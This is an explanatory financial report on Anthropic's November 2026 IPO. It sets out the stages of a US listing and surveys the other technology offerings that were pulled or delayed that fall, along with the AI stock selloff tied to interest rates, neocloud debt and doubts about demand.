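# Anthropic's IPO in the fall of 2026, when other technology listings were pulled

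## What are the steps of an IPO, and where was Anthropic in them in October 2026?

Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, first sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026. This initial public offering (IPO) raised a record $81.3 billion, but within a week the shares traded below the price buyers had paid. *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (Wang, 2026), a Reuters report published four weeks before the sale, described a fall calendar of technology IPOs with only Anthropic left on it. Several AI infrastructure companies, which build or rent out data centers and computing power, had delayed or withdrawn their listings. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, had postponed its own listing to 2027.

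Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and earns its money largely from businesses that use them. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI.

A company can abandon an IPO at almost any point before it sets the price, but the later it withdraws, the more it has given up and the more people notice.

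### From the first draft to the first trade

A US IPO usually starts in private. The company hires investment banks and lawyers and sends a draft registration statement, usually on Form S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The main part of the draft is the prospectus, where investors will later read about the company's accounts, business and risks. SEC staff review the draft before the public can see it, so people call this step a confidential filing, although the draft isn't technically a filing yet. According to the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), nobody has to sign the draft, and the company owes no registration fee until it files publicly. At this point the company can still change everything, including the number of shares, the price, the date and whether to sell at all. If it stops, it still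 has to pay its lawyers and auditors, and its managers will have spent a good deal of time on the work.

The SEC staff reply with written comments. They may want clearer accounting or a fuller description of some risk. The company answers and amends its draft, often over several rounds, and can't fully control how long this takes. Nscale, an AI infrastructure company, delayed its IPO partly because it had to deal with SEC comments, one person told Wang. Nscale had already filed publicly in September, so the exchange can continue after the prospectus is public. The SEC publishes these letters no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, when the shares are normally already trading.

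According to Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process*, one of the main benefits of the private phase is that a company can watch the market while it answers the SEC, then delay or drop the IPO without public scrutiny. A lawyers' note on JD Supra gives the motive as keeping investors from treating the company as "damaged goods". Without leaks, outsiders can't tell a company that has given up from one that is still answering the SEC's letters. Switch, a data center operator, had filed only confidentially when Wang reported its delay, and the news came from unnamed people. Any list of the IPOs that stalled in the fall of 2026 is therefore probably too short.

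After private review, the company has to file its registration statement publicly. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires it to do this, and to include the earlier drafts, at least 15 days before its roadshow, when the company and its banks market the shares to investors. The public version needs signatures, signed audit reports and the fee. Once it is filed, competitors, customers and journalists can read the accounts, and the company can't take them back. The company can still change the terms of the sale, and the first public version normally leaves the share count and price range blank. If the company delays at this stage, outsiders can see how long it has been since the filing. A withdrawal is more visible, because the company has to request it from the SEC in a public document. Kepuni Holdings, a Chinese manufacturer that had hoped to raise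 $15 million on Nasdaq, made such a request on October 19, according to Chittum (2026) in *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?*.

Shortly before or at the start of the roadshow, the company publishes the number of shares it plans to sell and a price range. The banks then collect orders from funds, recording how many shares each would take and up to what price. Besides large orders, the banks want long-only investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, which hold shares and do not bet on falls, because they give a new stock a stable base. If demand is weak, the company can lower the range or sell fewer shares, but it must disclose the change in a public amended prospectus. Gravitics Holdings, a developer of space systems, cut the size of its IPO by 60% on October 20, and the Chittum newsletter reported the cut the next morning.

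On the evening before trading starts, the company and its banks review the orders and agree on the offer price. The SEC declares the registration effective, and the banks sign a contract to buy the shares and resell them to investors. The company can withdraw at any time before that contract is signed. Oura, which makes smart rings, did so in September, a few hours before it was due to price, according to Chittum. A withdrawal this late is very visible, because investors have placed their orders, the press has reported the date, and the company can't point to an unresolved SEC letter as the reason. People conclude that too few buyers wanted the shares at the price the company had in mind. That needn't mean the business is bad. Jay Ritter, who directs the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, told Chittum that some of the companies that withdrew that fall would not accept a lower valuation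 than they had hoped for. But a company that returns a few months later will have to explain why its first attempt failed.

The next day, the exchange matches buy and sell orders to set the opening price, which may be far from the offer price. By then the company can no longer change anything, and it receives the offer price, less the banks' fee, whether the stock rises or falls that day.

Insiders and early investors usually agree not to sell their shares for some months after the debut, a period called the lock-up. During this period the float, the shares the public can trade, stays small. When the lock-up ends, many more shares may come up for sale.

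### The over-allotment option

Banks routinely sell more shares in an IPO than the company has offered. The over-allotment option, also called a greenshoe, makes this safe by letting them buy up to about 15% more shares from the company at the offer price, usually within 30 days.

Suppose a company offers 100 shares at $10 and the banks sell 115. The company delivers 100, so the banks have taken in $150 for 15 shares they do not own and must obtain.

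If the price rises to $12, buying 15 shares on the exchange would cost the banks $180, a loss of $30, so they use the option instead. They buy 15 new shares from the company at $10 each, for $150, and break even. The company has now sold 115 shares and raised $1,150 before fees, instead of $1,000.

If the price falls to $8, the banks don't use the option and instead buy the 15 shares on the exchange for $120. This closes the gap and leaves them $30 ahead, and the company has sold only its original 100 shares. The purchases also slow the fall by adding demand while others are selling. Once the banks have bought all 15 shares, though, they have no gap left to close, and the price depends on other buyers and sellers.

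The banks can also buy some of the shares on the exchange and the rest from the company. That's why the press often gives two figures for the money an IPO raised, one without the option and one with it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes an option of this kind for its banks. They could buy the extra shares at the offer price less the underwriting discount (the banks' fee), so they would earn that fee on those shares too.

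### Anthropic's calendar

Anthropic went into this process with plenty of cash. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that private investors led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital had invested $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That valuation included the new $65 billion (it was "post-money"), so the investors received a little under 7% of the company. Anthropic also reported that its run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion earlier that month.

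Anthropic filed confidentially four days later, on June 1. Companies don't have to disclose this step, but Anthropic (2026) announced it the same day and described it as an "option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review, depending on market conditions. The announcement gave no share count or price. Newspapers could now measure every change of plan against a known starting date, so Anthropic lost some of the privacy that a confidential filing usually provides.

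Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published the day after the filing, estimated that Anthropic could list by mid-August if it moved as fast as SpaceX, the rocket company that was about to go public. IPOs are usually rare in August because bankers and investors are on vacation, but Axios counted Anthropic among the few companies that could list "in any market at any time". Anthropic did not list in August, and the planned date became October.

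On September 18 the Wall Street Journal reported that the IPO had been delayed again, from October to November. According to Sina's *Anthropic推迟IPO至11月 考虑IPO前推新模型应战OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report, some advisers thought the extra month would let Anthropic show investors its results for the third quarter, which ended on September 30. They wanted newer results because OpenAI had released a strong new model, GPT-6 Astra, that month, and accounts that ended in June could not show whether customers were staying. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported at the same time that Anthropic was considering responding with a new model of its own before the IPO, and that it might wait until after the midterm elections on November 3.

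Anthropic also delayed its IPO, but at an earlier stage than Oura. It had not yet published a prospectus or named a price, so nobody could read the delay as investors' judgment of what the shares were worth. The reasons reported in the press concerned the company's figures and its competition with OpenAI.

By early October the plan was more specific. On October 1, Bloomberg and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'*, both reported that Anthropic was aiming for an IPO before Thanksgiving (November 26). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Eyes November IPO, Could Begin Marketing As Early As Nov 9* (2026) added that the roadshow might start in the week of November 9, with the IPO as early as mid-November. Three weeks later, people familiar with the plan gave Wang the same dates. They expected a public prospectus as early as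 late October but warned that all of it could still change.

When Reuters found that Anthropic was the only company on the IPO calendar, Anthropic was near the end of the private phase and had no public prospectus. On October 20 the Wall Street Journal had already published revenue and losses for the first half of the year from a draft of the prospectus, so investors were arguing about accounts that Anthropic had not released.

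Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on Monday, October 26, the date on the first page of the copy on the SEC's website. Under the 15-day rule, the roadshow could start as early as Tuesday, November 10, in the week it was supposed to begin. If Anthropic had filed after Thursday, October 29, it could not have started marketing by Friday, November 13, and the whole schedule would have moved toward Thanksgiving.

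In its notice of the filing, Anthropic (2026) said that its shares would trade on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT, but that it had not yet decided how many to sell or at what price range. The cover of the prospectus leaves both blank. Anthropic would sell new shares, and some existing holders would sell shares of their own and keep the proceeds. Buyers would have little control. Each Class A share on offer carries one vote, but a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has the general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.

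The missing price range mattered most because investors' expectations were changing. On the day of the filing, they expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, down from $2 trillion in August, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). A company that had set its price range in August would have had to lower it publicly, but Anthropic still had about two weeks to set one.

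### The market before the fall

Companies that planned a fall listing had made their plans in a very good year. The SEC (2026) reported in September that 208 IPOs in the United States raised over $137 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with 180 IPOs and over $27 billion in the first half of 2025. The number of IPOs rose by about 16% while the money raised grew fivefold, so most of the increase came from a higher average amount raised per IPO.

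Most of the rest was SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June, more than half of the total. Without it, the total was about $62 billion, still more than double the figure for a year earlier.

Other counts differ somewhat because they include different deals. Stout (2026), an advisory firm, counted 186 IPOs and $134.2 billion. S&P Global (2026) counted 192 IPOs and $153.3 billion, including SPACs, which are shell companies that list to raise cash and then buy a private business. In all three counts, the number of deals rose by between 12% and 16%.

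Stout counted 40 US listings in February 2026 and only 16 in March, before business picked up again through the spring. Worldwide, seven of the ten largest IPOs in the first half of the year priced in May and June, according to S&P Global. Anthropic submitted its draft during those months. Companies that submitted drafts in early summer could reasonably expect to find buyers in the fall.

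## Which other technology listings were pulled, and was Anthropic really the only one left?

Some companies called off their fall listings in September, and more did in October. On October 22, Echo Wang of Reuters wrote in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* that Anthropic was the only technology IPO left on the fall calendar. A day earlier, Chittum had asked in a Fortune newsletter whether Anthropic was the IPO market's last hope for the year. Together, the two journalists named nine other companies whose share sales had stalled, shrunk or gone badly.

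Much of Wang's reporting comes from unnamed sources. They said that Switch and Nscale had pushed back their IPOs, that few long-only investors had wanted Oura's shares, and that other companies were reluctant to compete with Anthropic for investors' attention and money. Nscale declined to comment, and Switch did not respond. For SB Energy, AirTrunk and Firmus, Wang relied on earlier Reuters reports.

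Chittum's cases are easier to check, but the deals are much smaller. Kepuni's request to withdraw is on the SEC's website, and Renaissance Capital, a research firm that follows IPOs, reported the cut at Gravitics. The two deals totaled about $65 million, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised.

Two days before Wang's article, Reuters covered several of the AI cases in *S. Korean firm's debut plunge adds to investor concerns about AI spending* (2026). Wang wrote that AirTrunk and Firmus had "pulled or paused" their offerings, while the earlier report specifies that Firmus shelved its IPO and AirTrunk postponed one.

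| Company | Business | Planned sale | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oura | Smart rings | Nasdaq, about $2.1 billion | Postponed on September 29, hours before pricing | "Uncertainty in the IPO market" |
| Elice | South Korean AI cloud services and software | Kosdaq, 201.1 billion won ($150 million) | Priced on October 6; fell 32% on its first day, October 20 | Completed its IPO |
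| Firmus | Australian AI infrastructure, backed by Nvidia | – | Shelved by October 20 | Reuters points to doubts about returns on AI spending |
| AirTrunk REIT | Data center property, backed by Blackstone | Singapore | Postponed by October 20 | As for Firmus |
| SB Energy | Energy and data centers, part of SoftBank | United States | Delayed by October 20 | As for Firmus |
| Kepuni | Chinese manufacturer | Nasdaq, $15 million | Withdrew on October 19 | – |
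| Gravitics | Space systems | United States, $50 million | Cut its offering by 60% on October 20 | – |
| Switch | Data center operator | United States | Moved to later in 2026, as Reuters reported on October 22 | Reuters points to interest rates and market swings |
| Nscale | British AI cloud services | New York Stock Exchange | Moved to later in 2026, as Reuters reported on October 22 | Partly comments from the SEC |

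A dash marks a detail that does not appear in Wang, Chittum or the October 20 report. A REIT, or real estate investment trust, is a company that owns property and pays most of its income to shareholders.

Kepuni is the only company here that either journalist says formally withdrew its registration. Most of the others could still resume their plans, and Elice had already sold its shares.

### Oura called off its sale before setting a price

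Oura had not gone public, although Wang mentions its "recent IPO". The company announced the postponement on the morning of September 29, and Telecompaper's *Oura postpones share offering amid IPO market uncertainty* reports that the SEC had not declared its registration effective. Wang's source was probably describing orders that the banks had collected during the roadshow. Fortune correctly reports that Oura stopped the offering hours before pricing.

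Oura had good figures to show investors. AP's *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026) reports 5.7 million paying members and expected revenue growth of 90% for the fiscal year about to end. Oura planned to list 50 million shares at $40 to $44 each. At the middle of that range, the sale would have valued the company at $13.5 billion.

Most of the money would have gone to existing shareholders, who were selling nearly three-quarters of the shares. *Why Oura really pulled its IPO* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Oura itself was selling 13.5 million shares. At $42 each, those would have raised about $570 million of the $2.1 billion total, before fees.

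Primack (2026) explained in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO* that this made the price especially important. A company that needs cash to expand may accept a lower price than it hoped for because it would otherwise have to delay the expansion, whereas an early investor who wants to cash out can keep the shares and try again next year.

Oura canceled the sale even though, sources told both Primack and Chittum, investors had ordered about five times as many shares as it was offering. Primack cautioned that these investors were not necessarily willing to pay the top of the price range. Funds also ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, and some plan to sell within days. So an offering can have plenty of orders and still lack the long-only buyers that Wang's source found missing.

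Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Chittum it was a bit of a stretch for Oura to blame the market. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had risen more than 13% in 2026 and was within 1% of its record. Jay Ritter, the University of Florida IPO researcher, said companies always blame market conditions and never admit to unrealistic hopes about their own value. Bloomberg had reported that some prospective buyers stayed away because they found Oura too expensive.

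Some of that reluctance was about the product. Kat Siu of IPOX, a firm that builds indexes of newly listed companies, thought the valuation could make sense for a digital-health platform but was high for a company that makes rings. Luria compared Oura with the exercise-bike maker Peloton and the camera maker GoPro, whose shares have lost more than 82% and 94% respectively since their IPOs.

Still, the S&P 500 is a poor guide to the demand for new shares. According to AP, Renaissance Capital attributed the third-quarter slowdown in IPOs partly to rising bond yields and the Federal Reserve's return to raising interest rates. Primack's source said bond yields and swings in the oil price were part of the reason Oura could not get the price it wanted. Higher yields tend to lower what investors will pay for shares, and Oura's owners would not sell for less. The evidence fits Ritter's view that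 the dispute was about price, but market conditions had helped to lower the price investors would pay.

Holtec Nuclear had also postponed its IPO earlier in September, citing energy costs, trade tensions, military conflicts and inflation, and Bamboo Insurance and Amaero shelved theirs at around the same time. Primack counted Oura's as the third official postponement that month and added that other companies had delayed informally. None of these four companies rents out data centers or AI chips, so the IPO market was already in some trouble before a series of AI infrastructure companies cancelled their listings in October.

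### Elice had already gone public

Elice provides AI cloud services and sells software for education and business, and it had been trading for two days when Wang's article appeared. Wang wrongly described it as a chip startup that had shelved its listing plans overnight, while Chittum had the correct version.

Reuters reported on October 20 that Elice set its price on October 6, raised 201.1 billion won and fell 32% on its first day. Dealogic, a financial data company, ranked it as South Korea's worst debut ever for a company that had raised more than $100 million. EconoTimes' *Elice Shares Close 32% Below Offer Price in Kosdaq Debut* (2026) gives a closing price of 61,500 won, down from an offer price of 90,500 won. Reuters gave the closing price as 60,500 won, but that would be a 33% fall, so the EconoTimes figure is probably right.

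Elice's shares began trading two weeks after they were priced, and AI stocks sold off in between. In the US the gap is normally one night, so an investor who buys at the offer price takes little risk that the whole market will move before the stock opens. Part of Elice's 32% fall was therefore a delayed reaction to the market, and the fall isn't directly comparable with a bad first day in New York.

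The same gap helps explain why the stock fell so far after institutional investors had ordered nearly 389 times the number of shares available to them. They placed those orders before the selloff. Elice had also set its price at the top of the proposed range, making the stock more vulnerable if investor sentiment worsened.

Elice's revenue tripled to 34 billion won in the first half of 2026, and it made an operating profit of 10 billion won after a loss a year earlier. But it planned to spend most of the IPO money on portable data centers and related equipment, and investors had become wary of such plans. The first-half profit was little evidence that customers would rent data centers Elice had not yet built. Ke Yan, head of research at Shenton Research in Singapore, told Reuters that investors were now looking closely at customer contracts and committed revenue.

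Elice kept the money it had raised, and the investors bore the loss. This was probably worse for companies still waiting to list than a cancellation would have been, because fund managers who had just lost a third of their money on one AI infrastructure company had good reason to ask for a lower price from the next. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the Swiss bank Swissquote, called the debut a warning for upcoming AI listings, though she thought one piece of good news could bring the rally back.

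### Nscale and the other AI infrastructure companies

Nscale's delay had at least two causes that did not depend on the stock market. One, according to Wang's source, was that Nscale had to answer the SEC's comments, which can delay an IPO even when investors are eager.

The second was Nscale's own business. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* examined it on September 29, soon after the public filing. Nscale, which rents out AI chips, was growing quickly and had a large backlog of contracted revenue, but it had not yet built data centers that its plans depended on. A contract to supply computing power brings in money only when the building, the electricity and the chips are in place, and any of these can be late.

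Newspapers often attached the figure of $35 billion to Nscale's IPO. That was most likely the valuation Nscale hoped to reach, since it would be an extraordinary amount for a company of this kind to raise by selling shares. Nscale had not published the size of its offering.

Nscale's timetable continued to slip. In October, Wang's sources still expected the IPO later in 2026. On November 10, The Telegraph reported that executives were considering pausing the IPO until the following year, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026).

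Nscale nevertheless updated its registration statement that week. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reported the new figures on November 13. For the first nine months of the year, the company estimated that its revenue was 14.4 times the year-earlier level and that it had lost $1.69 billion. It also reported $5.52 billion of debt. The share count and price range were still blank. Nscale evidently wanted to keep the option of going public, but it was not ready to start a roadshow.

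Much less is known about the others. Switch had made no public filing that could confirm the date or size of its offering. Reuters wrote that Firmus, AirTrunk and SB Energy had made their decisions "in recent days", as investors reconsidered whether companies that build AI infrastructure could earn enough to justify the cost. This is a plausible reason for three similar companies to stop at about the same time, but it comes from the journalists, and Reuters quotes none of the companies giving it. Some of them may also have had problems of their own, as Nscale did.

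### Was Anthropic the only one left?

Taken literally, Wang's opening line is too strong. Gravitics makes space systems, which most people would call technology, and it was still trying to sell shares on October 20, though it had reduced the number. Wang's own sources also expected Switch and Nscale to list later in 2026, although neither had a firm date.

As far as public filings showed, the claim was right for large US technology IPOs in the following few weeks. If Switch had filed publicly on October 23, the day after the article, the 15-day rule would have prevented it from marketing shares before November 7, shortly before Anthropic planned to start. Nscale had filed in time, but it still had no price range on November 13. Neither company could easily have reached the market before Anthropic.

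Wang's "calendar" covered IPOs that were still to come, and neither Wang nor Chittum listed the technology companies that had completed one since the start of September. The two articles therefore don't show that technology IPOs had stopped altogether. The SEC's count for the first half of the year averages about 35 US IPOs a month across all industries, many of them small. Articles about the state of the market seldom mention small companies such as Kepuni and Gravitics unless something goes wrong, so successful small IPOs are easy to miss.

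Foreign listings change the answer again. At least one AI infrastructure company, Elice, completed an IPO that October.

In *Anthropic Will Be The Last AI IPO Of 2026, As Industry Collapses*, an opinion piece published on October 20, McIntyre (2026) went further than Wang and predicted that no other AI company was likely to go public before the end of the year. McIntyre relied mostly on the high cost of borrowing for data centers and on Elice's first day. That evidence is a fair reason to doubt that companies like Nscale could list soon, but it is less relevant to AI companies that don't need to borrow for construction. "Collapse" was also a strong word, since two of the delayed companies were still aiming to list in 2026.

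Matt Kennedy, a senior strategist at Renaissance Capital, was more hopeful about Anthropic's position. He told Chittum that investors who make money on one IPO tend to put it into later ones, so a success for Anthropic could help other companies' IPOs into 2027. His argument depends on how the shares perform after the sale, because buyers who lose money have less to reinvest and are probably less willing to reinvest it.

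Anthropic's IPO may also have helped deter other listings. Two people told Wang that other companies did not want to compete with it for institutional investors. Fund managers have limited cash for new shares and limited time for meetings, and a very large IPO takes up a lot of both. Anthropic's eventually raised $93.5 billion, including the over-allotment option, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). A company hoping to raise a billion or two in the same fortnight might well have decided to wait.

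If so, the market was less unwelcoming than the empty calendar suggests, since some companies could have sold their shares but preferred a quieter month. It is impossible to tell how many did this. Neither of the two people identified a company that had moved its date for this reason, and outsiders can't distinguish a company that steps aside for Anthropic from one that can't find buyers.

### How often do withdrawn IPOs return?

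*Second time lucky?* (2008), a paper by the finance researchers Craig Dunbar and Stephen Foerster, found that only about 9% of US companies that withdrew an IPO between 1985 and 2000 later completed one.

The other 91% didn't necessarily fail, since a company that sells itself to a competitor or raises money privately may no longer need the stock market. The period also predates 2012, when US companies first gained the right to submit drafts confidentially. Before then, companies had to file publicly from the start, so even early withdrawals were visible. Many companies that give up early now leave no public record. Those that withdraw publicly today have often come further through the process, so their chances could be better or worse than 9%.

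The figure applies most directly to Kepuni. It does not apply to Oura or Nscale, which postponed their listings. A company that postpones can leave its registration statement with the SEC, update the accounts and resume when it likes, as Nscale did with its new filing in November. A long postponement can still turn into a withdrawal, and companies have good reason to prefer the milder word "postponed".

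The companies also differ in how long they can wait to go public. Oura told investors that it was profitable, and existing shareholders would have sold most of the shares in its IPO. After the IPO was cancelled, its chief executive, Tom Hale, said that the company could choose when to list. That was probably true, though he had an incentive to say it.

By December 4, 2026, Nscale had put off its IPO to 2027, but it still needed to raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity for data center construction, according to a Chinese news report of that date, 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026). Anthropic was the largest customer waiting for the computing power from those data centers.

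## Why did investors turn against AI companies in the fall of 2026?

Oura called off its IPO when US stocks were close to their record high, and stocks set a new record a week later. The Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, closed at 27,599.79 on October 6 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026). By December 4 it had fallen 12.4%, to 24,186.78 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30 large companies from many industries, lost only 1.5% over the same period. Investors were mainly selling technology stocks, and AI infrastructure stocks were among those that fell the most.

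### The market from October 6 to December 4

| Date | Nasdaq Composite that day | Below the October 6 record | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | +0.4% | – | Chipmakers report strong demand |
| October 14 | −1.9% | 3.3% | Inflation rises; CoreWeave falls 15.5% |
| October 22 | −2.6% | 5.8% | Technology companies report results and spending plans |
| November 5 | −5.5% | Nearly 12% | Investors react to the midterm elections |
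| November 19 | −2.3% | 13.5% | Investors expect a December rate rise |
| December 4 | −2.4% | 12.4% | OpenAI misses a revenue target; Nvidia delays a filing |

At first the losses were narrow. On October 22 most US stocks rose and the Dow edged up, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). By November 19 the selling had spread. More than 90% of S&P 500 stocks fell that day, the index's sixth straight daily loss. The Dow closed below 50,000 for the first time since early June, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) reports.

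Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The S&P 500 rose as much as 1.3% on strong demand for them, then closed 2% lower. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, went from a gain of 10.5% to a loss of 6.1%, according to The Daily News' *Wall Street continues on losing streak as Dow drops 1,100 points* (2026).

Chip stocks did much worse than the Nasdaq as a whole. The Philadelphia Semiconductor index fell 6.7% on October 22 and another 12% on November 5, or about 18% for the two days combined.

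These falls followed large gains. The Nasdaq was up almost 19% for the year on October 6. By December 4 it had lost most of that gain but was still up about 4%.

### Rising interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had started raising interest rates again to slow inflation. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and lower the value of shares, even in companies with no debt.

A share is worth the cash its owner can expect from the company in the future. Investors pay less for cash that arrives later, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. If government bonds start to pay more, investors also want a higher return from shares, which are riskier. For a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate, a standard formula gives the value:

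value = cash flow / (required return − growth)

Suppose a company produces $1 billion a year in cash for its owners, growing by 5% a year. If investors require a return of 9%, the company is worth $1 billion / (0.09 − 0.05), or $25 billion. If they require 10%, it is worth $1 billion / (0.10 − 0.05), or $20 billion. Its value falls by a fifth, from 25 times cash flow to 20, even though its business hasn't changed.

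A company with no growth would lose only a tenth of its value, because its multiple would fall from about 11 to 10. Fast-growing companies lose more because more of their value comes from cash they are expected to generate many years from now. The formula can't value a company like CoreWeave, which spends more than it takes in, but it shows why AI stocks are sensitive to interest rates.

The timing also somewhat supports this explanation. On October 14 a report showed that inflation had accelerated in September. Investors concluded that the Fed was more likely to raise rates, and AI stocks pulled the market down more than any others, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). The Fed left its benchmark rate at 3.75% to 4% later that month. But the meeting's minutes, published on November 18, showed that almost all officials expected to raise it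 in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). Stocks fell sharply the next day.

AI companies were partly responsible for higher interest rates. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said on November 19 that building AI infrastructure was adding to inflation. Data center builders compete for workers, equipment and electricity, which pushes up prices. The Fed responds by raising rates, which makes new data centers more expensive.

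Still, interest rates can't be the whole explanation. When the Nasdaq set its record on October 6, the yield on 10-year US government bonds was about 5.28%, and 30-year yields were close to levels last seen in 2002. By December 4, the 10-year yield had fallen to 5.02%. If government bond yields had been the only factor, AI stocks should have gained a little.

It is even clearer that something other than interest rates must have started the October 22 selloff. The 10-year yield fell by 0.193 percentage points to 4.952% that day, its largest one-day drop since the US regional bank crisis of March 2023, according to the South Korean market report *뉴욕증시, AI 수익성 우려에 기술주 급락…반도체지수 6.7% ↓* (박, 2026). Yields fell partly because frightened investors were moving money from stocks into government bonds, so the drop was a result of the selloff.

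Investors require a return equal to the yield on a safe bond plus an extra return for risk. In the fall of 2026 the safe yield fell slightly, but investors began to demand a much higher extra return for lending to AI infrastructure companies.

### CoreWeave and the cost of borrowing

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that buy AI chips, usually from Nvidia, and rent out the computing power. It had about $50 billion of debt and was losing money. Its shares fell 15.5% on October 14, the day of the inflation report, and its bonds also fell.

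When a bond's price falls, its yield rises, because a new buyer pays less for the same interest. The yield on CoreWeave bonds due in 2031 passed 16% on October 15, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). That was roughly 11 percentage points more than the US government paid.

Investors can also buy a credit default swap, a kind of insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults. In mid-October, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt cost about $10 a year. BNN Bloomberg reports that this price implied a chance of nearly 63% that CoreWeave would default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. The true chance was probably lower, because the price includes compensation to the seller for taking the risk. The estimate also depends on how much lenders would recover after a default. By November 5, the cost had risen to a record of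 almost $12.70.

Investors had reason to worry about CoreWeave, although its chief executive tried to reassure them by pointing to its large backlog of signed contracts. The company planned to spend $35 billion to $39 billion in 2026 on chips, data centers and other equipment, while analysts expected revenue of nearly $13 billion and a loss of $2.13 billion. Even if it put all its revenue toward that spending, it would have to raise at least another $22 billion. Borrowing that much at its 16% bond yield would cost about $3.5 billion a year in interest, more than a quarter of its expected revenue. CoreWeave could probably borrow at a lower rate by offering chips or customer contracts as security, but the bond yield shows how risky lenders thought it was to lend to the company without security.

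Infrastructure companies suffered most because they have to borrow to pay for land, electricity connections, buildings and chips before a customer pays any rent. If interest rates rise in between, their costs go up while the rents in contracts they have already signed may stay the same. If construction is late, they owe interest on a building that earns nothing. The chips also lose value as better ones come out, so a neocloud may have to borrow again to replace them before it has paid off the first loan.

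BCA Research, an investment research firm, described CoreWeave as a "highly indebted play on future data center demand". Its analysts said other technology companies also depended on how fast people adopted AI but were, on average, much less sensitive to interest rates, according to KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*.

Share prices followed the same pattern. On November 5, Amazon and Alphabet, which can pay for much of their construction from existing profits, each fell 2.2%. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell 10% and 15%. Both had lost at least half their value since October 6, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

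CoreWeave's shares rose 25% on November 11 after an encouraging earnings report, then dropped 7% the next day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026). Swings this large suggest that investors had little idea what the company was worth. That was bad for other companies that wanted to list, because banks usually price a new stock by comparing it with similar companies that already trade. Nscale and Firmus would have had to set their prices while CoreWeave, the most obvious comparison, was this volatile.

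Even very rich companies were reaching the limits of their cash. US technology giants planned to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. In October, Meta reported higher revenue than analysts had expected and gave an optimistic outlook. But it also raised the lower end of its spending forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion and said it would issue a new class of non-voting shares to help pay for AI. Its stock fell about 7% on October 22. Michael Antonelli, a market strategist at the wealth manager Baird, said investors' worries had shifted from the technology itself to how everyone could raise the money at the same time.

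### Doubts about future demand

This borrowing makes sense only if customers eventually pay enough for the computing power. By October many investors doubted they would, although Wang noted that some did not expect AI spending to slow.

Demand for chips was strong. On the day of the October record, Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, said the world still wanted more computing power than the industry could supply. On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and above the roughly $109 billion analysts had expected. It predicted about $130 billion for the next quarter, compared with analysts' forecast of about $125 billion. Nvidia's shares rose, then gave up the gain.

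Investors had good reason not to be fully reassured by Nvidia's revenue, which comes largely from companies building data centers. It measures what those companies are spending rather than what they will earn. If they were building too much, Nvidia's sales would still be excellent until they stopped.

The revenue of companies that sell AI to businesses and the public is a better guide. In early December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. On December 4, after this news, shares of AMD and Broadcom each fell around 8%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Shares of Oracle, which builds data centers for AI companies, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

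This was the most direct evidence of weak demand that fall, but it came from a single company. OpenAI's latest model had received a muted response, so some customers may have chosen a competitor rather than spent less on AI. The news also came about six weeks after Firmus, AirTrunk and SB Energy stopped their IPOs. In October investors were worried about demand several years away, and nobody had figures to settle the question.

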